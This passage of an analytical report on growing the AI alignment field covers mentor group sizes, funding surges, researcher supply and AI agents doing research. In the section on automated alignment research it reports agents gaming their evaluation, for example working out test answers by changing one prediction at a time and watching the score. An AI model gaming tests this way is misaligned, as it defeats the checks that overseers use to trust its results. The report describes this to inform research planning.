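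Large groups could still be a good use of mentors even if the gap is real and this large. With survival 40% lower, a large group produces more future mentors than a small one if it has more than 1.67 times as many students (1 / 0.6). For example, if half of the students in a group of four survive, the group produces two future mentors. If only 30% survive in a group of 12, the expected number is 3.6. The large group is therefore better for the field when mentors are the constraint and students are plentiful, even though each student has worse prospects, but when students are the constraint, the field should spread them among more mentors.

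### Do the two studies conflict?

They measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement.

| | Economics | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of size | A school's cohort, and each adviser's recent students | One mentor's students over about ten years |
| Outcome | Papers within six years | Training a student of one's own within 25 years |
| Treatment of sorting | Averages by school and cohort | Matching on publication records |
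| Result for larger groups | No detectable loss | Survival 30–40% lower |

An economist who publishes two good papers and then joins a bank counts as productive in the first study, but a chemist with the same history counts as a dropout in the second. A programme can also grow by assigning students to advisers with room for more, even if a busy mentor would do worse with another student.

These differences don't entirely remove the conflict. The economics study also examined individual advisers' loads and found no harm from heavy ones, and the laboratory study found lower citations as well as lower survival. The effect may differ between fields, because a doctoral student in economics often works alone and has several advisers, while a chemist depends on one laboratory for equipment, materials and a place in its projects.

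The economics study deals with the sorting of students among advisers more convincingly than the laboratory study, which matches students on their publications. That matching can't account for ambition, or for a preference for industry that leads someone to choose a large, well-connected laboratory. However, the economics study's reassuring result comes from eight rich departments and may not hold where almost every adviser is fully occupied. A good next step would be to average the laboratory data by department and cohort, to show whether the loss remains once sorting within departments is removed.

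Evidence from mathematics further weakens the case for a simple rule about group size. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the records of 114,666 mathematicians to study how many students a mentor's own students went on to train. Those whose mentors had few students trained 37% more than expected. In the published version, *The role of mentorship in protégé performance*, when a mentor had many students, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Nobody assigned students to mentors at random, so the later students may have differed from the earlier ones to begin with. Still, a single estimate of a mentor's capacity may not hold for a whole career.

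### When mentors leave for outside reasons

The most convincing evidence that mentors matter comes from events that students didn't choose. In 1933 the Nazi government began expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. By the end of 1934 it had removed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost nobody. Most of those expelled soon emigrated, so they could hardly keep supervising unofficially, and universities took years to fill the posts.

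Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' earlier papers, then compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't. The comparison works if results in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

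| Outcome for students | Average | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large. They are also consistent with the one adviser effect that survived in economics, since both studies measured mentors by the mentors' own research.

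The expulsions changed both the number and the quality of professors, sometimes in opposite directions. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematicians, but the department's measured quality rose because those who stayed had better records on average. Such cases let Waldinger estimate the effect of quality separately from the effect of the student-to-professor ratio. He told Times Higher Education that the harm didn't come merely from higher ratios, and he recommended large doctoral programmes at a few strong universities.

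This is good evidence that mentors improve their students, but much weaker evidence that crowding is harmless. The ratio counted all mathematics students, but only about 8% of them took a doctorate, and most trained as schoolteachers. A department could have many undergraduates while its professors still gave the few doctoral students plenty of attention.

Waldinger also used the expulsions to study the professors who stayed. In *Peer Effects in Science*, he found that the quality of local colleagues didn't affect professors' productivity, although it mattered a lot for doctoral students. He attributes the difference to young researchers not yet having a network outside their university. Newcomers to alignment are probably in a similar position, so a shortage of mentors would hurt them much more than it hurts established researchers.

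### How Tokyo physicists fared under a new adviser

The German estimates concern whole departments. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) isolates the effect of individual advisers by using professors' departures from the University of Tokyo's physics programme. When a professor retires, moves or dies, their students usually stay and continue under someone else. The data cover 119 advisers and 1,484 students.

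A new adviser may be better or worse than the old one. If advisers matter, departures should therefore make students' results more varied, without necessarily raising or lowering the average. Kikuchi and Nakajima compared each group's doctoral output with its own output at master's level, which removes differences in ability. They then compared that change with the change for other students of the same original adviser. If β is the extra variation after a departure, then

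β = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance in adviser quality and ρ is the correlation between the quality of the old adviser and that of the new one. Nobody knows ρ, but it can't be lower than −1, so σ² must be at least β/4.

By this cautious estimate, having an adviser one standard deviation better raised a student's doctoral output by at least 0.54 standard deviations. On a simpler measure, the number of first-authored papers in leading journals, the increase was 0.64 papers, compared with an average of 0.39 per student.

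About 14% of the students changed adviser between the two degrees, and just over half of those changes followed a departure, so the result probably depends on only about a hundred students. It held when Kikuchi and Nakajima excluded retirements, which students might have foreseen. Losing an adviser might also set some students back and help others, which would increase the variation even if all advisers were equally good. Kikuchi and Nakajima found no significant average effect of departures, but that doesn't rule out such a mixture.

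### Mentors with the same record and different results

A mentor's measurable record may not show what makes the mentor good. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) grouped mentors who were similar on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They studied students who had graduated before the prize, so none could have chosen the mentor because of it.

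Students of the future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes as students of the matched mentors, and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Both groups had started their careers at universities of almost the same rank. For about ten years, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, 28 a year compared with 37, before they overtook the others, so judging mentors by their students' citations five years after graduation would have favored the wrong mentors.

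Students may still have noticed talent that the 11 attributes don't capture, and a mentor who wins prizes may know the people who award them. The comparison is therefore less reliable than one based on expulsions or deaths. Students in the same data did worse when their mentor had more students, which fits the laboratory study better than the economics study.

Co-authorship doesn't seem to be a good measure of how much attention a student received. In the laboratory sciences, students who wrote more papers with their mentor during training did better later, but in economics, writing with an adviser made no difference. Ma and colleagues found that students who wrote a larger share of their work with their mentor were less likely to win a prize. A joint paper can be a sign of close teaching, a favour to the student, or a failure to become independent, and counting papers doesn't show which.

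### The best number for the field

A mentor who takes on another student usually gives up some research. Suppose a student would gain *g* from a mentor's undivided attention, each student in the group reduces everyone's gain by *d*, and each costs the mentor *k* of their own research. With *n* students, the mentor adds

V = n(g − dn) − kn

and this is highest when

n* = (g − k) / 2d

All the quantities are in the same unit, for example good papers a year. If g = 1, d = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the best number is four:

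| Students | Gain per student | Total gain | Mentor's research lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Each student in the group of four gains a third less than a mentor's only student would, but four still gives the field the largest total gain. To show that groups are too large, a study would therefore have to find that adding a student reduces the total, not just that each student gains less in a larger group.

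The best number of students depends heavily on the mentor. For an outstanding researcher who loses 0.6 per student, it falls to two. If a research manager takes over enough supervision to cut *k* to 0.1, it rises to 4.5. When *d* is close to zero, as the economics results suggest, the formula sets no useful limit, and the mentor should keep adding students until they run out of hours or *k* starts to rise.

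If one student's stipend would have produced 0.2 papers if spent elsewhere, the funder should also subtract 0.2 from *g*, which lowers the best number of students per mentor from four to three. A shortage of money therefore makes smaller groups sensible even when mentors could take more students.

Mentors may also take on fewer students than would be best for the field. Supervision reduces a mentor's own research, so a mentor who values a student's gain only half as much as that research would choose three students in the first example. Paying mentors to supervise, or giving them more credit for it, could then expand capacity without adding mentors.

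### From doctorates to fellowships

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* notes that most scientists train for several years under just one or two mentors. A doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours over five years. A MATS fellow may get as little as 12 hours with a mentor over twelve weeks. The effects found in Germany and Tokyo probably would not carry over in full to such a short period.

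The sorting problem does carry over, and is probably worse. MATS's mentors and applicants rank each other, so a mentor whose fellows do well may simply have had first choice of applicants. Comparing fellows by mentor would require the rankings as well as the results.

Short programmes also take more of a mentor's time per week of research. Suppose a mentor spends ten hours choosing a project and getting a fellow started, then an hour a week on supervision. A 12-week fellowship takes 22 hours, or about 1.8 a week. With a six-month extension, the average falls to about 1.3, and over a five-year doctorate it is barely more than one. On these figures, a mentor could supervise more fellows at once if the fellowships were longer, but would train fewer people a year. A mentor with four places could train 12 fellows a year by filling them three times, but would average fewer than one graduate a year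 if the places were for five-year doctorates.

Fellows may also gain something different. Twelve weeks is little time to learn how to choose good problems, which Tokyo's physics students practise for years, but it may be enough for a mentor to find out whether someone can do research and to give the kind of personal recommendation that alignment employers trust. A mentor can judge eight people more easily than train them. If fellows benefit mainly from being assessed and recommended, larger groups would harm them less than the laboratory evidence suggests, and the field could expand its fellowships considerably before it ran short of mentors. It would still need people to supervise the fellows once they had jobs.

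## What happens when budgets or researcher numbers change suddenly

Studies of single grants and single mentors compare researchers while the field around them stays the same. Unlike one more grant, doubling the money for a whole field can change what a researcher costs, how many students choose the subject and how many people compete for each post, because every employer then tries to hire from the same group of people. To study these effects, economists look at periods when a government suddenly spent much more on science, or when many scientists suddenly arrived from abroad.

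### How much of a larger budget goes into pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reasons that if people are the only input, research spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay. When the number of researchers can't change, extra spending only raises pay, and an employer can gain a researcher only by hiring one away from another employer.

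Usually the number changes somewhat. If ε is the supply elasticity, then

N = k · w^ε

where *N* is the number of researchers, *w* is their pay and *k* stands for everything else that makes the field attractive. If the whole budget *B* goes on pay, then B = w · N. The first equation gives w = (N/k)^(1/ε), and putting this into the second gives

B = N^(1 + 1/ε) / k^(1/ε)

So *N* grows in proportion to B^(ε/(1+ε)), and pay grows in proportion to B^(1/(1+ε)). Doubling the budget then has these effects:

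| Supply elasticity ε | Extra researchers | Rise in pay | Cost of one more researcher, in salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | Nobody to hire at any price |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 3 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 2 |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 88% | 7% | 1.1 |

The last column is 1 + 1/ε, measured at the starting point, and includes raises for everyone already employed. In the 80,000 Hours example, ε = 1, so an eleventh employee costs twice the old salary.

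The formula underestimates how many researchers a larger budget adds when the field also buys compute, because alignment research buys too few chips to affect their price. Suppose each researcher costs $150,000 in pay and $100,000 in compute, and ε is 0.5. Doubling the budget then increases the number of researchers by about 35%, rather than the 26% the formula gives.

In every field, the value of ε depends on the time period. Within a few months, employers can hire only people who already have the skills. Over several years, higher pay can also persuade students to train for the field and researchers in nearby subjects to switch to it.

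### Defence money and engineers' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared federal research spending with scientists' pay in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did defence-related work. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that the data ran from 1968 to 1994. Pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in both groups, so federal spending is the more likely cause.

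Postrel writes that most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee's figures imply a smaller share. He calculated that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in pay. If an estimate is 50% too high, a third of the apparent gain isn't real, and if it is 30% too high, a little under a quarter isn't. If research spending were all pay, those shares would put ε between 2 and 3.3. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money buys equipment, so pay must have risen more to account for the whole overstatement.

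Goolsbee also points out that the raises affect employers who get no federal money. A computer manufacturer without a defence contract has to match what defence contractors pay electrical engineers, and can then afford less research of its own.

The supply of researchers responds slowly partly because training takes years. Romer suspected that students also didn't know what they would earn, which would keep higher pay from attracting them. His assistant asked 60 leading US graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none supplied its graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included salaries in the first packet they sent.

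### What the NIH bought when its budget doubled

The US Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the real increase at 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, or 66% using an index of the prices that biomedical researchers pay. This implies that research costs rose only about 6% faster than consumer prices, so probably only a small part of the money went to higher pay, a smaller part than Goolsbee's estimates would suggest.

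One reason is that laboratories could recruit abroad. The number of postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after their doctorate) rose by 18%, and much of the increase came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. The number of senior academics in the life sciences grew by 13%, and both groups grew much less than the budget.

After 2003 Congress nearly froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by 6.6% from the 2004 level. But the people who had entered during the boom were still there and still needed grants. Adding together new and experienced applicants for the NIH's standard research grants gives these totals:

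| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 31% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% |

By 2006 the NIH had almost twice the money it had in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, but it was making fewer of these awards, and an applicant was a third less likely to succeed. Winning also took longer. The share of first-time winners who succeeded without having to revise and resubmit their proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007. Anyone looking at the queue of applicants in 2006 would have correctly concluded that the field lacked money, but the earlier increase in funding had helped to create that shortage.

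Freeman and Van Reenen explain the cycle with a model that economists normally use for investment in machinery:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t−1)

Suppose a field of 1,000 scientists loses 5% of them each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 2,000 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000. Demand for recruits falls by about two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget, and the people most affected are those who started training during the boom.

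Fast growth is also wasteful if disruption rises faster than the rate of expansion. If opening *x* laboratories in a year causes x² units of disruption, opening 50 in one year causes 2,500 units, while opening ten a year for five years causes 500.

It is hard to tell whether the doubling produced more science. In *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, Sachs looked for a jump in publications to match the jump in money. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, he found that biomedical publications from US laboratories had kept growing at a steady rate. Biology and medicine didn't increase their share of US scientific articles either, despite receiving a larger share of the basic research budget. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and publication counts don't measure quality.

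A few years may also be too short a time to judge the effects of a funding change. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined all significant postwar changes in research funding at five major federal agencies. They found that increases outside defence raised innovation and business productivity in the long run, with estimated returns of 140% to 210%. A sudden rise in funding can evidently benefit the economy even when it is a poor way to expand a field quickly.

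### The price of a change of subject

A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from other subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured what this costs, using NIH calls for proposals on particular topics. The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Myers measured how far each scientist's research was from a call's topic by how much the wording of their earlier abstracts overlapped with that of the call. He then estimated how much more money it took to attract applicants whose research was further from the topic, allowing for scientists also considering who else would apply.

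Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the working paper's estimate that moving a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In the working paper, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed research to be about equal to those of undirected research. The published version is more favourable to directing research, because more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

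His estimate is for scientists who already had a research programme to give up. New doctoral graduates have less to lose by moving, so the same money should attract more junior researchers than potential mentors.

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, consider direct funding and tax credits the most productive policies in the short run, and think the supply of trained people matters more later. This seems to contradict Goolsbee, who argues that a fixed supply of people limits what money can do at first. Part of the explanation may be that funding can affect existing scientists immediately, though imperfectly, while training new ones takes years.

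### Soviet mathematicians arrive in America

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the average American mathematician.

Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other and had specialised in different areas. Americans who worked on differential equations, for example, suddenly had many new competitors, and statisticians had few. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference to study 29,392 Americans. For each one, they calculated the correlation between the fields that person had published in and the fields Soviet mathematicians had published in. They then estimated

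y = α + δ + controls + θ(T × overlap) + error

where *y* is a mathematician's papers in a given year, *T* is 1 from 1992 onwards, and α and δ remove anything permanent about the person or common to everyone in that year. The controls adjust for experience. The coefficient θ shows whether Americans with more overlap did worse after 1992 than their own past and the general trend would predict.

Going from no overlap to complete overlap reduced an American mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years. That is a third of the average output, but almost nobody overlapped completely. Among doctoral advisers, the average overlap, measured as a correlation, was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.01 papers a year. Borjas and Doran still found the effect when they allowed each field of mathematics to follow its own trend.

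For the field as a whole, they predicted how much Americans would have published from how output had changed with experience before 1992.

| Papers a year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

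American output was 236 papers below the prediction, with a 95% interval from −607 to +135. If the émigrés' 371 papers had simply added to American output, the total would have been 371 above the prediction. So in the 1990s, several hundred outstanding researchers didn't add nearly as many papers to the total as they published.

The evidence for later years is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. For the whole period to 2008, Borjas and Doran used a different prediction of output without the influx. Total output was 284 papers a year above that prediction, with an interval from about −40 to +610. That range includes both zero, which would mean no net gain, and the 432 papers a year that émigrés published, which would mean no displacement.

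### Why more mathematicians didn't mean more mathematics

Universities created very few new posts. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time doctoral staff in US mathematics departments that awarded doctorates rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and the number fell at the 82 strongest departments. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle into American mathematics, but all of them refused.

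An émigré who got a post therefore usually took one that an American would otherwise have had. Unemployment among new American mathematics doctorates reached 12% in 1991. Young mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' were much more likely to stop publishing, while the effect on those with ten or more years' experience was small and mostly not statistically significant. In the fixed-proportions model, American mathematics was short of money, so a sudden increase in people could do little but change who held the jobs.

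The émigrés also became mentors. Their students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though good students may have sought them out. But only 3% of students had an émigré adviser, and students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields did worse. Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect on the average student was slightly negative.

Counting papers may hide some of the benefit, because journals have limited space and a better paper may replace a weaker one without changing the total. A field can gain a great deal from a visitor's help without publishing more. In 1990, for example, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

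Other groups of immigrants did raise output. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany. Most of the gain came from new researchers joining those fields. *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?* (Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle, 2010) compared US states from 1940 to 2000 and found that patents per head rose by 9–18% when immigrant graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point.

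These results are consistent with the one for mathematics, because immigration seems to raise output when employers can expand and otherwise mainly to displace people. A company that expects to profit from an invention can create a job for another chemist, and a patent office doesn't have a fixed number of patents to award.

### Hiring in a market that AI companies dominate

Alignment recruits many of its researchers from machine learning, where AI companies set the pay. To include this, the supply equation needs the pay available elsewhere, *v*:

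N = k · (w/v)^ε, which makes N proportional to (B/v)^(ε/(1+ε))

If AI companies double their pay and alignment's budget also doubles, the number of alignment researchers stays the same. If the budget doesn't change, the number falls by 21% when the elasticity ε is 0.5 and by 41% when it is 3. A high elasticity makes donations more effective, but the field also loses more people when AI companies raise pay.

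The supply of researchers to a small field can be highly elastic even when the total supply of scientists is nearly fixed. If machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers and alignment needs another 200, alignment can recruit them from other work without raising pay much. Goolsbee's result concerns spending large enough to affect whole professions. Alignment's difficulty is more likely that its employers must pay close to the going rate or find people who will accept less because they care about the work. More money can raise offers to the going rate, but employers may quickly run out of people who will accept much less.

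Data on the pay gap are poor, partly because AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares. A company can move one of its own engineers to an alignment team without a pay cut, while a nonprofit has to persuade that engineer to leave for lower pay. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 620 technical staff, 90 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Even if that count misses many of the companies' researchers, a large part of the field works for employers who don't set the market rate. When a company hires from a nonprofit, the nonprofit reports a shortage of people, but alignment research as a whole may lose nobody.

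The number of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600, and a curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. If the elasticity of supply, ε, were 0.5 and nothing else had changed, doubling the number of researchers would have taken four times the pay and eight times the budget. With ε at 3, it would have taken 26% more pay and 2.5 times the budget. Unless pay quadrupled, either supply was fairly elastic or the field became more attractive for other reasons. The second explanation is very plausible, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made the risks of AI much more prominent. Separating the two would require pay records from before and after a change in funding unrelated to interest in AI.

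Whether grants make established researchers switch is also uncertain. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many would consider it, but an application takes only days to write, and switching can mean giving up years of accumulated expertise. Myers's estimate suggests that the answer will depend on how far the new subject is from the researcher's current one. Someone who studies how language models represent facts can move into alignment with the same tools and much of the same literature. For most machine learning researchers, moving to the mathematical theory of agents would be a much larger change, and a grant of ordinary size probably wouldn't be enough.

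### Juniors arrive before mentors do

In alignment, as in biomedicine during the NIH boom, the number of juniors can rise quickly. If the whole AI safety field, technical and non-technical, had 1,100 staff and grew by 21% in a year, it would add about 230 posts, or one for every ten fellows Zurek expected to finish programmes in 2026. Staff who leave would open some more posts, and some fellows will return to their studies or attend a second programme. Even with three times as many new posts, though, most fellows wouldn't get one. This is evidence against a general shortage of newcomers, although employers may still find few who can work independently.

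Senior people take longer to train. Suppose it takes five years in the field to become a mentor, nobody leaves and every recruit starts as a beginner. At 21% growth a year, the field is 2.6 times as large as it was five years earlier, so at most 39% of its staff could mentor. If a surge of money raised growth to 50% a year, that share would fall to 13%, and each mentor would have nearly seven juniors instead of fewer than two. A field that was short of money could therefore become short of mentors within a few years. Experienced machine learning researchers who moved into the field could fill some of the gap sooner, as could AI systems if they took over part of the work.

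## How AI systems that do research change what is scarce

Alignment organisations now use AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. In the model with fixed proportions, output depended on how many researchers had both a salary and a supervisor. Agents weaken that dependence, because organisations can buy computing time to run agents that do some of a researcher's work.

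How much this helps depends on what people still have to do. Suppose a share *s* of the time in a project goes on work that agents can do, agents make that part *g* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The number of projects a team completes is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If a research team spends three-quarters of its time coding and running experiments, and AI agents do this work ten times faster, the team completes 3.1 times as many projects. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would complete four times as many, because people would still need as long as before to choose questions and judge results. If each project also needs extra checking that takes a tenth of the original project time, the tenfold speedup lets the team complete 2.4 times as many projects instead of 3.1.

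### Agents that do alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude model an open alignment problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

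The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, but another method worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they applied it badly. The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. Some, for example, worked out the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

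*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced known safety failures with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger experiment, in which agents worked on ten failures in small, openly available models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours on each idea they proposed.

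The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts.

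An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the $4 covers only running the agent's own model, not the chips it used to train other models.

The two larger experiments gave different results on whether agents need human direction. In the April experiment, agents that each received a different broad direction did much better than agents that received none. In the August experiment, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference. For that experiment, Chen and colleagues used a newer model and gave every agent a survey of earlier research, which may have taken the place of a researcher's guidance. The survey also meant that human ideas influenced both groups. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach that people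 had published in 2023.

To make the problems solvable, people still had to choose the failures and inspect examples by hand before accepting each benchmark. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The final checks still left a judgement to make, because the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, but it still passed the automated check because the samples were so small. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them.

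Whether checking a result costs more than computing it depends on how long the checking takes. At $150 an hour, checking would have to take over 120 hours to cost more than the $18,000 April experiment. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't give a figure. A million dollars would pay for 55 such experiments. One person working 1,800 hours a year could check 45 of them in that time if each took 40 hours to check, but only nine if each took 200.

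### What happened when programmers sped up

Software companies have used agents for longer, so they have better data on what becomes scarce next. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer, and did so after ten months. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI use.

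The number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review covered much of what people no longer reviewed. Developers didn't reverse changes any more often than before, so the reduced human review did no obvious harm, though design problems can take years to surface.

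AI developers show signs of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. AI-written changes were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

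The gains from AI shrink later in the process. *AI boosts worker productivity*, by Eastwood, describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work unattended, whose effect on releases the researchers didn't estimate, so 140% is probably a fairer comparison with the 30%. More new apps also appeared in app stores, but downloads didn't rise to match.

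In research teams, as in these companies, many people can produce work but fewer are experienced enough to check it. The speed-up may be larger in research, because researchers often write new code for each experiment, and He and colleagues found a 44% gain in newer code but no clear gain in old code. The finding that less review did no visible harm is much less likely to carry over, because faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, while a wrong conclusion about whether a model is deceptive can go unnoticed. The app store evidence also suggests that a field could publish many more papers without producing more that anyone uses.

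### Fewer juniors now, fewer mentors later

People MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected demand for juniors who do technical work to fall within two to five years. Most technical organisations currently prefer people who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority expect people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

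He and colleagues found a more even pattern. AI use raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the grade above, and the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. But they measured output by counting code changes, while the complaint MATS heard was about quality, so both findings could be right.

If employers do hire fewer juniors, the shortage of mentors could get worse. Suppose the invented field has 160 juniors and 40 mentors, juniors need five years to become mentors, and a quarter of those who reach that point stay and supervise. If the field gains eight mentors a year this way and loses four, the number of mentors grows by four a year. Halving the number of junior posts would stop that growth, but only after several years, so employers would have little reason to notice in time.

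Agents could also ease the shortage by reducing the supervision each project needs. Suppose a three-month project takes 60 hours of a mentor's time, and the mentor has 240 hours, enough to supervise four juniors with one project each. If agents catch routine mistakes and cut supervision to 36 hours per project, the mentor can oversee six or seven projects. But if agents also let each junior finish three projects in those three months, about two juniors are enough to fill the mentor's hours. The mentor's output rises by two-thirds, but the number of training places falls by nearly half. The remaining juniors would get more practice at choosing questions and might be ready to supervise sooner.

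### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence on a whole organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

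The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate measures progress in what models can do rather than progress in alignment, and METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

A doubling of progress implies that AI has sped researchers up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas model, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to quadruple to double progress with the same compute. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty,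 that AI may have sped researchers up about tenfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute more of the credit. In the model Tadepalli uses,

progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

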